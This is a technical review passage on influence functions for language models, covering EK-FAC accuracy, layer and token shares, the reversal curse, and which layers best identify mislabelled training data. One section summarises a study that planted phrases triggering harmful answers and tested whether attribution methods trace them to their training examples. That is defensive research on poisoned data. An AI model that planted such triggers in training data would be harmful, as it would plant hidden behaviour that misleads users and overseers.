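Repeating the EK-FAC calculation on Pythia with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Layer profiles may vary too, because each layer's share is part of an influence score that may change from run to run.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extended the method to cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Its case studies trace facts and stereotyped answers from dolly-v2-3b, an open model whose training data are public at both stages, to pretraining texts. However, finding relevant texts does not show that the layer profiles hold. One could check this directly by computing the layer shares for the same 16 queries on an open model large enough for its influential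 texts to match the queries in theme.

### The effect of word order

The influence rankings also exposed a weakness involving word order. For the query about the first President of the United States, the top sequences consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name "George Washington". This order stayed the same in the larger models, even though the wording varied a good deal.

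Grosse and colleagues tested this with facts they made up, so that the model could not have already learned them. One query was the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other was "Gleem is composed of" with the completion "hydrogenium and oxium". They then wrote possible training sentences and computed the influence of each. The sentences did not have to be in the real training data, because the formula needs only a sentence's gradient.

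Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and deleting the name removed nearly all of it. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced the influence substantially, although the sentence states the same fact. The remaining influence did not change when Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the name alone and not from the name's connection to the office. The sentences about gleem showed the same pattern.

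Translation showed the same effect. For a query with an English paragraph followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 sequences also had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages in these sequences cut their influence at least tenfold. In their printed example, influence fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a sequence containing only Mandarin scored 0.020, so most of the influence left after the swap did not depend on the English text. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, a drop of nearly tenfold.

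The failure is surprising because the same model transferred information between languages. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown and water queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the top English sequences for the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

### Reading in the lower layers, predicting in the upper layers

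Grosse and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the word-order effect. A transformer processes the preceding words from the bottom layers upwards, building more abstract representations, and must compute the details of the next word in the top layers. For the query about the first President, the lower layers should therefore represent "The first President of the United States was", and the upper layers "George Washington". In a training text that starts with "George Washington", these roles are reversed. If the layers do not share weights, an update to how the lower layers represent the name does not directly change how the upper layers predict it.

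To see how this would affect an influence score, suppose a model has four parameters, each with a curvature of 1. The first two are in the lower layer and are used to read the description ("first President") and the name, respectively. The other two are in the upper layer and are used to predict the name and the description, respectively. On the query, the model reads the description and predicts the name, so the gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0). A training text that also puts the description first has the same gradient, so its influence is 1 + 1 = 2. If the text puts the name first, its gradient is (0, 1, 0, 1) and its influence is zero.

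Now suppose that one parameter handles both reading and predicting the name, and another handles both for the description. The query and both training texts then have the gradient (1, 1), so word order makes no difference.

EK-FAC rules out one way the reversed text could help. If the true curvature matrix had an entry linking the "read the name" parameter to the "predict the name" parameter, changing the first would also change the second, and the reversed text would generally get a nonzero score. EK-FAC drops such entries, so the calculation assumes part of the separation that the hypothesis is meant to explain. Grosse and colleagues also cautioned that models might learn to generalise across word orders during full training by some nonlinear route that influence functions miss. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires actually training models.

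### Training on facts in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts had the name first and others the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. When questions followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered 50 per cent correctly for facts with the name first and 96.7 per cent for facts with the description first. When questions reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0 and 0.1 per cent respectively. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, to show that facts can be reversed, did not help.

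They also checked whether the model had learned something too weak to show up in its answers. They tested whether, given a description, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to another name from the same fine-tuning data. Across 12 fine-tuning runs on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, they found no significant difference. Like the Mandarin-only text, this comparison separates knowledge of the relation from mere familiarity with the name.

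The two studies have different weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning and artificial sentences, while Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models but relied on a chain of approximations. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the word-order effect is not just a product of EK-FAC. It is little evidence about which layers are involved, because any mechanism that stores the two directions separately would give the same result.

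Later work narrowed down what a model needs to answer in reverse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. Training on the reversed text also makes a model predict each name from words that originally came after it, which ordinary training never does.

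*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) isolated this factor using training methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, reached 86.4 per cent accuracy. Gemma-3 4B, which reads from left to right, reached 45 per cent with a version of the method adapted to it. When the researchers stopped hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero in both models. To answer reversed questions, the models had to be trained to predict the name, not just shown the whole sentence.

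The researchers then looked inside the models for a single record of each fact that could be used in both directions. In the MLP layers, the activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and another one. For Gemma, the other fact could be unrelated, while for BERT it was mainly about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, though they could not rule out a nonlinear link. This supports the idea that models represent a name separately when reading and when predicting it, but it does not show that one entry lies in the lower layers and the other in the upper layers.

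### Giving reading and predicting a common representation

Wang and Sun (2025) provide the closest test of the proposed mechanism in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They too suggest that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when the entity is the subject of a sentence and in its upper layers when the entity is the predicted object, and fails to connect the two representations.

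Wang and Sun first gave small transformers an easier task, in which every person and relation had its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw many facts in both directions and others in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. Still, models with 1, 6, 12 and 18 layers all succeeded, and the set-up didn't require their layers to share weights.

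When Wang and Sun replaced each person's vector with a two-token name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0 per cent. It stayed at zero when the model used the same token vectors for input and output, which is a limited kind of weight sharing between the bottom and top of the network. A two-token name has no single input vector, so the lower layers have to assemble its representation. Sharing the vectors of single tokens does not connect that representation to the one used for prediction.

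They then changed the model's prediction target from the next token to the representation that its own lower layers form when they process the right name. Reading and predicting now used the same representation, and the model could reverse many facts that it had seen in only one direction. This is good support for the central idea of Grosse and colleagues, but it comes from small models and artificial data, and the design relies on knowing in advance where the representations form.

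Even with a common representation, performance fell as the models became deeper and as more people shared a first or last name. Some deeper models dropped almost to zero when 20 people shared each name token. Wang and Sun attribute this to a second cause, which they call entanglement. Similar names activate overlapping sets of neurons, so learning about one person also changes the representation of another. A memory layer that keeps names apart improved the results considerably, but it did not help an ordinary transformer without the common representation. This suggests that the missing connection between reading and predicting is the more basic obstacle.

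However, the effect does not depend on having separate lower and upper layers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that it occurs even in a one-layer transformer. The proof relies on an asymmetry in the weights. How strongly A predicts B is separate from how strongly B predicts A, and training on "A is B" need not increase the second. The same asymmetry appeared in the paper's experiments with a 24-layer model. The split by depth that Grosse and colleagues describe may therefore be how a more general problem appears in deep networks.

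A more direct test would train two deep models on invented facts, identical except that one uses the same weights in every layer. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) found that sharing weights across layers made transformers better at combining familiar operations in new ways, but its tasks did not include reversing facts. If the model with shared weights still failed on reversed facts, the separation between layers could not be the main cause of the failure.

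### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

Researchers can also look for the layers that change when a model learns a fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on invented film casts, then copied parts of the fine-tuned weights into the original model while it ran. This let them use the new weights at one word of the prompt and the old weights everywhere else. For a prompt about an actor's co-star, using the new weights only at the actor's name and at the last word before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

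In some cases one of the two places was enough. Nief and colleagues infer that a model can attach the co-star's identity to the actor's name as it reads the name, or retrieve it just before answering. To find out which parts retrieve it, they used the reversal curse. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders, so that only the second learned the direction the test required. They then copied parts of the second model into the first at the last word of the prompt. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrices that write the attention heads' results into the residual stream, transferred most of the knowledge.

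These results partly support the division between reading and predicting. The late MLPs held knowledge of the specific direction the model had to predict, and simple facts also had most of their influence in the upper layers. But a model that attaches the answer to the actor's name while reading it is doing more than representing the words it has already seen. The output matrices of the attention layers also mattered, but the 2023 influence calculations left out all attention weights.

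In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) showed that the depth at which a model stores a fact affects how the model can use it. They taught OLMo-7b, an open model, two kinds of invented fact. One kind was like "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. The other was like "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the test asked for the mayor of the city with a certain temple. Before fine-tuning, they froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8, so that the model had to store the facts in the rest. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers. A rank of 0 is best, and a model that had not learned the facts scored about 9.

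| Frozen layers | Residence fact | Language question | Mayor fact | Temple question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whether they were stored in the early layers or the last ones, but each location supported only one kind of inference. To answer the language question, the model has to recall that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then work out the language, so a residence fact stored in the last layers becomes available too late for the second step. To answer the temple question, the model has to identify Tokyo before it can use the new fact about the mayor. If that fact is stored in the early layers, those layers have already run by the time the model identifies Tokyo.

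This supports a premise of the word-order hypothesis, that a change at one depth may not help a computation at another. However, Feng and colleagues tested chains of two facts, not reversed facts.

Feng and colleagues' results also complicate the finding that the influence for simple facts lies in the upper layers. When they fine-tuned all the layers and then reset the first 24 to their original weights, the average rank of the residence facts worsened from 0 to 5.1. Resetting the last 8 layers made no difference, so these new facts depended mostly on the first three quarters of the network. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the first 24 layers overlap with what Grosse and colleagues counted as the upper third. Feng and colleagues also taught the model facts it had never seen, whereas an influence score for the composition of water estimates how one more copy of a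 text would affect a model that already knows the answer.

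## How accurate are the layer and token shares?

A layer or token share can be wrong because the total influence score is wrong, or because the calculation divides an accurate total in the wrong proportions. Researchers have tested the totals many times, with mixed results for EK-FAC and much better results for some newer methods. They have hardly tested the division, and the clean split into layers depends on an assumption that the more accurate methods don't make.

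### What the total estimates when training stops early

The influence formula describes how the minimum of the training loss moves, but training stops before a language model reaches one. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues asked what the formula estimates in that case. According to Grosse and colleagues, Bae's team separated five sources of error and found that three dominated, all due to incomplete training or to many solutions being equally good. They proposed a different target for the formula, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is well defined even for a partly trained network.

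To compute it, start from the trained parameters $\theta_s$, put a small weight $\epsilon$ on the training sequence $z$, and find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on its training data. For a language model, $D_i$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new predictions. The last term penalises movement of the parameters, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. If $\epsilon$ is zero, it is best to stay at $\theta_s$, since moving can only add a penalty. For a small $\epsilon$, the parameters move by $-\epsilon\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The substitute matrix $G$ and the damping are exactly right for this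 problem, rather than numerical repairs.

The PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model, which is different from retraining. A retraining run starts from new random weights, uses the data in a new order and may settle on a different solution. A text's influence can also change during training, and the PBRF captures only its influence at the end. Grosse and colleagues left open how well the PBRF reflects the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

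They did test how closely EK-FAC matches the PBRF. For small networks trained on tabular data and images, they minimised the objective above directly and correlated the results with EK-FAC's scores for 500 training examples. For the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated the minimum with many optimisation steps and averaged over five queries, including the ones about shutdown and paperclips. EK-FAC matched the PBRF more closely than a plain product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature, and about as closely as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method. They did not run this test on the 52-billion-parameter model used for the main layer profiles.

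EK-FAC treats layers as independent and LiSSA does not, yet their accuracy is similar. This does not establish that the assumption does little harm, because two methods can agree equally well with the PBRF while making different errors. LiSSA has errors of its own because researchers often stop it before it converges. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, so a hundred steps of size 0.01 would add about 1.

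### The case against influence functions in 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) concluded that the methods then available mostly failed. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each test output, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential was of the expected kind.

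Li and colleagues set three tasks. The first was to trace a harmful answer to the harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset. The second was to match a test question to training questions of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic. For the third, they planted phrases that trigger harmful answers, and the methods had to find the training examples containing the same phrase. They tested LiSSA, an approximation called DataInf that needs less compute, and the plain gradient product, and compared these with a simple search for training examples that produce similar internal activity in the model. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 in per cent.

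| Task | Three influence methods | Similar activity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same type of arithmetic | 98–99 | 100 |
| Same trigger, one in use | 72–73 | 100 |
| Same trigger, five in use | 26–42.6 | 100 |

These figures measure whether a method finds examples of the right category, which may not be the examples that changed the model most. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion task and a grammar task, examples chosen by influence produced worse models than those chosen by similar activity. On arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well.

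They diagnosed three causes, the most technical of which concerns damping. They argue that when the curvature matrix has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by it then changes little, which would explain why methods with and without curvature gave similar results. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the effect of this multiplication depends on the directions in which the gradients lie. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient of a small regression network's measured output lay almost entirely in directions where the loss does curve.

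The second cause was uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the influence methods rose and fell during fine-tuning, so the choice of checkpoint affected the result. The third cause was that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other. This is a good reason not to judge a text by how far it moves the parameters, but it is a weak objection to the influence formula, which accounts for the direction of the movement by multiplying it by the query gradient.

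Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Some of their poor results may also be due to averaging influence over layers, which can hide a layer whose own ranking is good. Their study still shows that a plausible formula can rank examples badly, but later work has shown that much of the error comes from the approximations.

### Better agreement with retraining

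The usual retraining test now removes many examples at once. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, measure each model's loss on a query, and compare it with the sum of the influence scores for that model's subset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses is 1 if the method orders the subsets perfectly and about 0 if its ordering is no better than chance. Removing a single example is a much noisier test, because its effect is tiny compared with the differences between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that poor results on single removals do not prove that influence functions are wrong.

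Wang and colleagues improved the calculation with ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's estimate and corrects it over a few hundred steps using the full Gauss-Newton matrix, including the entries that link layers. The correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. One setting was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where the test required 1,000 fine-tuned models. In an image network with convolutional layers, the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. However, EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutions, so that gain does not measure the error caused by treating layers as independent.

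*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does not assume that training reached an optimum. It works backwards through every step of the training run to compute how the final output would respond to a small change in the weight of each example. When a random 1 per cent of the data was removed, its predictions correlated with the results of retraining at 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The older methods tested, including EK-FAC, reached correlations of about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

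The scores for MAGIC and ASTRA are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA by removing half of the data and averaging the real outcomes over different random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the starting weights and data order fixed, so that only the data could change the result, and its accuracy fell as they removed more data. Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which rules out hundreds of queries on a large pretrained model. MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which small changes to the data have steady effects, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that the method's validity depends on the training recipe.

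The older formula also has some theoretical support. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long enough training run gives the influence-function answer plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network predicting the strength of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training, but this doesn't show how closely either one matches the results of retraining.

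For pretraining, the best recent evidence comes from small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. For queries that only the model with the full data got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by how much more each favoured the correct version of a query than an incorrect one.

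For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although many of the other sentences had related grammar, such as "The boy hurt his knee". K-FAC, the version without corrected eigenvalues, did best on all four grammatical patterns. For facts, no method exceeded 35 per cent. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent named both.

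Given that result, if a text ranks highly because it mentions Paris, its layer shares may describe where the model learns to predict "Paris" rather than where it learns that Paris is the capital of France. The problem may be smaller in the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied. The texts they found for simple facts often did state the fact, and Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to the same length, which favours very short sentences.

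### Dividing the total when layers interact

Even a perfect total would not settle the layer shares. Return to the two-layer example, in which the query gradient is (2, 1), the training gradient for the whole sequence is (1.5, 2), and the curvatures are 4 and 1. With independent layers the shares are 0.75 and 2, for a total of 2.75. Now suppose the curvature matrix also has an entry of 1 linking the layers:

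$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total falls to 1.83. It is now a sum of four terms, because the training gradient for each layer can change the parameters of both layers. Each term in the table is the query gradient for the row's layer, times the matching entry of $G^{-1}$, times the training gradient for the column's layer.

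| | Text pushes on layer 1 | Text pushes on layer 2 | Sum by query's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 moves | 1.00 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| Layer 2 moves | −0.50 | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| Sum by training text's layer | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

Summing along the rows credits the layer whose parameters move. The training text pushes both parameters up, but raising them together disturbs the rest of the training data more than raising either alone. The best compromise raises layer 2's parameter by 2.17 and lowers layer 1's by 0.17, so layer 1 gets a negative share. Summing down the columns credits the layer the text pushes on, which gives layer 1 a share of 0.5. Both divisions add up to the correct total, and neither is mathematically more correct. A researcher could also split the two mixed terms equally, which would give layer 1 a share of 0.08 and layer 2 a share of 1.75.

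Each of the original shares, 0.75 and 2, is still the influence the text would have if only its layer could change and all the others stayed frozen. EK-FAC's layer shares estimate this quantity. When layers interact, these separate effects no longer add up to the effect of changing the whole network.

Token shares are more robust in this respect. The training gradient is a sum over token positions whatever the curvature, so each position still has one well-defined contribution. In the earlier example, the tokens had gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), and their shares fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and from 2.25 to 1.5. The percentages stay the same here, but in general they would change. A cell of the influence breakdown belongs to a layer as well as a token, so it lacks this advantage.

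Hong and colleagues measured how ignoring interactions between layers affects influence scores in digit-recognition networks. They replaced the exact Hessian with K-FAC one approximation at a time and recorded how much each step reduced the scores' agreement with retraining. Treating layers as independent accounted for 9 per cent of the total loss of agreement in their shallowest network and 26 per cent in an eight-layer one. After the eight-layer network had trained ten times longer, the figure was 47 per cent, although the same step caused only 8 per cent of the error in the curvature calculation.

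This problem may be smaller in language models because they choose among a very large vocabulary. Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the entries linking different blocks of parameters become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows. But that proof covers networks at random initialisation, and Hong and colleagues found that interactions grew strongly with depth, so it is unclear whether the argument holds for a deep, trained transformer.

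*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) models interactions between training examples but still assumes zero curvature between layers. ASTRA doesn't make this assumption, so its scores have no unique split across layers. They would be easiest to split by the training text's layer, because ASTRA multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature before comparing it with the training text. MAGIC's scores could be split similarly by recording which layer's parameters each example changes at each step, but Ilyas and Engstrom report only whole scores.

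### Damping and missing weights

When the layers are independent, applying the same damping of 1 to both shifts part of the example score from layer 2 to layer 1, as shown earlier. Above a damping of 5, layer 1 has the larger share, which approaches 60 per cent as damping grows. In that limit, curvature no longer matters and the shares follow the gradient products, which are 3 for layer 1 and 2 for layer 2. Researchers comparing layers should therefore repeat the calculation with several damping values and check whether the order of the layers changes.

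Damping also makes interactions look less important. With the linked layers and a damping of 1, one way of dividing the score gives 0.22 and 0.94, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.67. The two results are closer together than before, but the total has fallen to 1.17, and heavy damping can remove useful information. When Wang and colleagues discarded the low-curvature directions, which damping weakens, in two image networks, agreement with retraining dropped markedly. They did not measure the effect layer by layer.

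The shares also leave out the influence that acts through weights outside the MLPs. Grosse and colleagues held the attention weights, embeddings and normalisation parameters fixed because the MLPs contain most of the parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. If a profile places 30 per cent of the influence in the middle layers, that means 30 per cent of the MLP influence. If a text acted mainly by changing attention, the profile would show only how the rest of its influence was distributed.

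If the omitted weights interact with the MLPs, even the MLP figures may be wrong. Suppose layer 2 in the example stood for attention weights that the researcher left out. Layer 1 would then receive 0.75. If both sets of weights were free to change, it would receive −0.33 or 0.5, depending on how the influence is divided. Including attention could therefore change the sign of an MLP share as well as its percentage.

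### Changes that need several layers at once

Even if the calculation included every weight and every entry of the curvature matrix, it would still be a linear approximation. Suppose an output equals the product of two weights in different layers, $w_1 w_2$, and both weights are 0.1. Raising one of them to 1 increases the output by 0.09, so the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.18 from raising both. The actual gain is 0.99. The missing 0.81 comes from changing both weights together, so it can't be attributed to either layer alone.

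An induction head and the earlier head that feeds it are likewise of little use without each other, so a gradient taken before either head works gives both little credit. The Gauss-Newton approximation makes this worse by treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues note that, for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, the part of the Hessian it discards is zero within each layer and can be nonzero only between layers.

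MAGIC can capture such a change if it happened during the recorded training run, because it differentiates through the steps in which the layers changed together. But its predictions are linear in the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one set of gradients is used to predict the effect of removing any subset. The predicted effect of removing two texts is therefore always the sum of the effects predicted for removing each one alone, even if only removing both would prevent a circuit from forming.

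### Testing the shares themselves

The validations of EK-FAC, ASTRA and MAGIC all compare whole scores with the PBRF or with retraining. They don't test whether the layer or token shares are correct, and an accurate total is weak evidence that they are. In the example with independent layers, swapping the correct shares of 0.75 and 2 would leave the total unchanged, so no test of totals could detect the error. Researchers have compared how well each layer's scores find mislabelled examples, and have used retraining to test influence on individual induction heads. Neither test shows whether a whole model's layer shares are in the right proportions.

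A researcher could test layer shares directly on a small model by freezing every layer but one, minimising the PBRF objective with the extra training text, and comparing the change in the query's log-probability with that layer's share. Repeating this for each layer would show whether EK-FAC estimates the separate effects accurately. Unfreezing all the layers together would then show how much they interact, measured by the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

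Testing token shares requires a different intervention. The researcher would keep the text intact but let only one position contribute to the weight gradient, then take a small gradient step and measure its effect on the query. Dropping one token's term from the loss is easier, but it would test output-token influence instead of ordinary token shares.

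## Do different layers pick out different training data?

Rankings of training data from different layers often disagree. Grosse and colleagues saw this when they ranked texts separately for each third of their 52-billion-parameter model. Researchers have since measured the disagreement in smaller models, usually to learn which layers give the most useful scores when they can compute influence in only some of them. Their answers range from the first layer to the last, and depend on the model, the influence method and how they combine the scores.

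### The case for the first layer

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* against the common shortcut of computing influence from the last layer alone. They described a "cancellation effect", which arises when training examples push a weight strongly in opposite directions, so that it hardly moves. Each example can still get a large influence score through that weight, although the weight contributed little to what the model learned.

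They measured the effect with a ratio. For a group of weights $W$,

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

Here $c$ runs over the saved checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at each. The numerator adds up the sizes of all the pushes, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved. If one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4, the pushes total 9 but the weight moves by only 1, so the ratio is 9.

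The ratio was especially high for biases, the constants added to a layer's outputs, which almost every training example affects. In a small convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic, it was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. To test whether this mattered, Yeh and colleagues deleted the training examples that most supported a prediction, retrained the network and measured how far its score for the correct class fell. The average fall was 0.036 when the influence calculation included the biases and 0.065 when it excluded them, although the network had only 102 biases.

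They then compared the layers, leaving out the biases. If the influence scores are good, deleting supporting examples should lower the network's score for the correct class, and deleting opposing examples should raise it.

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation ratio | 1,863 | 2,019 | 3,126 | 2,966 | 2,368 |
| Change after deleting supporting examples | −0.077 | −0.075 | +0.012 | −0.016 | −0.065 |
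| Change after deleting opposing examples | +0.045 | +0.022 | +0.006 | −0.032 | +0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave better scores, but comparing only four layers can't establish that cancellation was the reason. The gradients of different examples also became more alike in later layers. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

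The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings. A training example has no gradient for the embeddings of words it doesn't contain, so the embedding layer's influence score is a sum over the words that the training and test examples share. The score also depends on how the model used each word, because the gradient passes back through every later layer before it reaches the embedding. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs containing "not". The gradients for that word had a similarity of 0.34 between two examples with "I do not like", but −0.05 when one example used it in "not only". Sentences with no other words in common can still receive a score, because they share the markers at the start and end of every text.

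Splitting this sum by word gives a kind of token share for the embedding layer. One test comment calls someone "too lazy to remember anything", and one training comment contains "too lazy to fix tags yourself". The influence between them was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. The same training comment influenced a different test comment mainly through the word "end".

The embedding scores also did well on BERT models fine-tuned to classify text. Yeh and colleagues deleted the examples that most supported a prediction about toxic comments. The model's score for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average when they chose the examples using the embedding, and by 0.013 when they used the last layer. For news topics, the falls were 0.166 and 0.021. These tests compared the embedding only with methods that use the last layer, not with the layers in between. Yeh and colleagues noted that their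 last-layer result might not hold for models that generate text.

### Removing mislabelled examples

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Dmytro Vitel and Anshuman Chhabra tested the layers between the first and the last. They used RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. Their eight datasets came from GLUE, a collection of short English tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

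For each dataset, they flipped 20 per cent of the training labels and fine-tuned the model. They scored up to 4,500 training examples by their influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent and fine-tuned again from the start. If the scores are good, this removes most of the mislabelled examples and raises accuracy on a separate test set. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds.

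They computed scores separately for the embedding, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head, which outputs the label. They used three influence methods: TracIn (here a plain product of gradients), the cosine similarity of the gradients, and DataInf, which also approximates curvature. The fine-tuning used LoRA on the query and value matrices, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to and what it copies from them. The scores for the attention layers therefore excluded MLP weights, which Grosse and colleagues included in theirs.

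On Mistral, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15 per cent higher than the worst layer, which was usually the classification head. The first half of the attention layers generally did best. On Qwen, the best results came mostly from layers 7 to 13 of 28. On RoBERTa-Large, by contrast, DataInf did best with the last six layers and TracIn with the embedding. The recommendation by Yeh and colleagues therefore held for TracIn on the model most like those they had studied. In all four models, the added matrices that act on what attention heads copy worked best for finding mislabelled examples.

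On Llama, no setting in the main comparison beat removing 30 per cent of the data at random. Many mislabelled examples received high scores, as if they were helpful. Vitel and Chhabra suspect that the model's 16 layers were too few for reliable scores. They later found that cosine scores from a single matrix in layer 8 or 9 did beat random removal. But they chose those layers by checking which ones best found the labels they had flipped, and somebody cleaning a real dataset would not know which labels were wrong.

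Cancellation was a poor guide to which layers work. The embedding had the lowest average cancellation, as Yeh and colleagues had found, but within each group of layers the correlation between cancellation and accuracy after retraining was only between −0.3 and 0.3. Vitel and Chhabra measured cancellation at one checkpoint instead of over the whole training run, so they did not exactly repeat the original measurement.

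Cancellation can also be harmless, for a simple reason. Suppose a clean example pushes a weight up by 1 and a mislabelled one pushes it down by 1, so the two cancel completely. If a validation example also pushes the weight up by 1, the product of its gradient with the clean example's is +1 and with the mislabelled example's is −1, so this weight separates the two. Vitel and Chhabra proved that weights with high cancellation can improve the separation of clean and mislabelled examples, though they acknowledge that such weights can also worsen it.

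### Averaging and voting

The scores fell into three groups, corresponding to early, middle and late layers. Scores within each group largely identified the same training examples as influential, but correlations between the groups were weak. Different layers may therefore expose different mislabelled examples, and averaging scores across layers can hide them.

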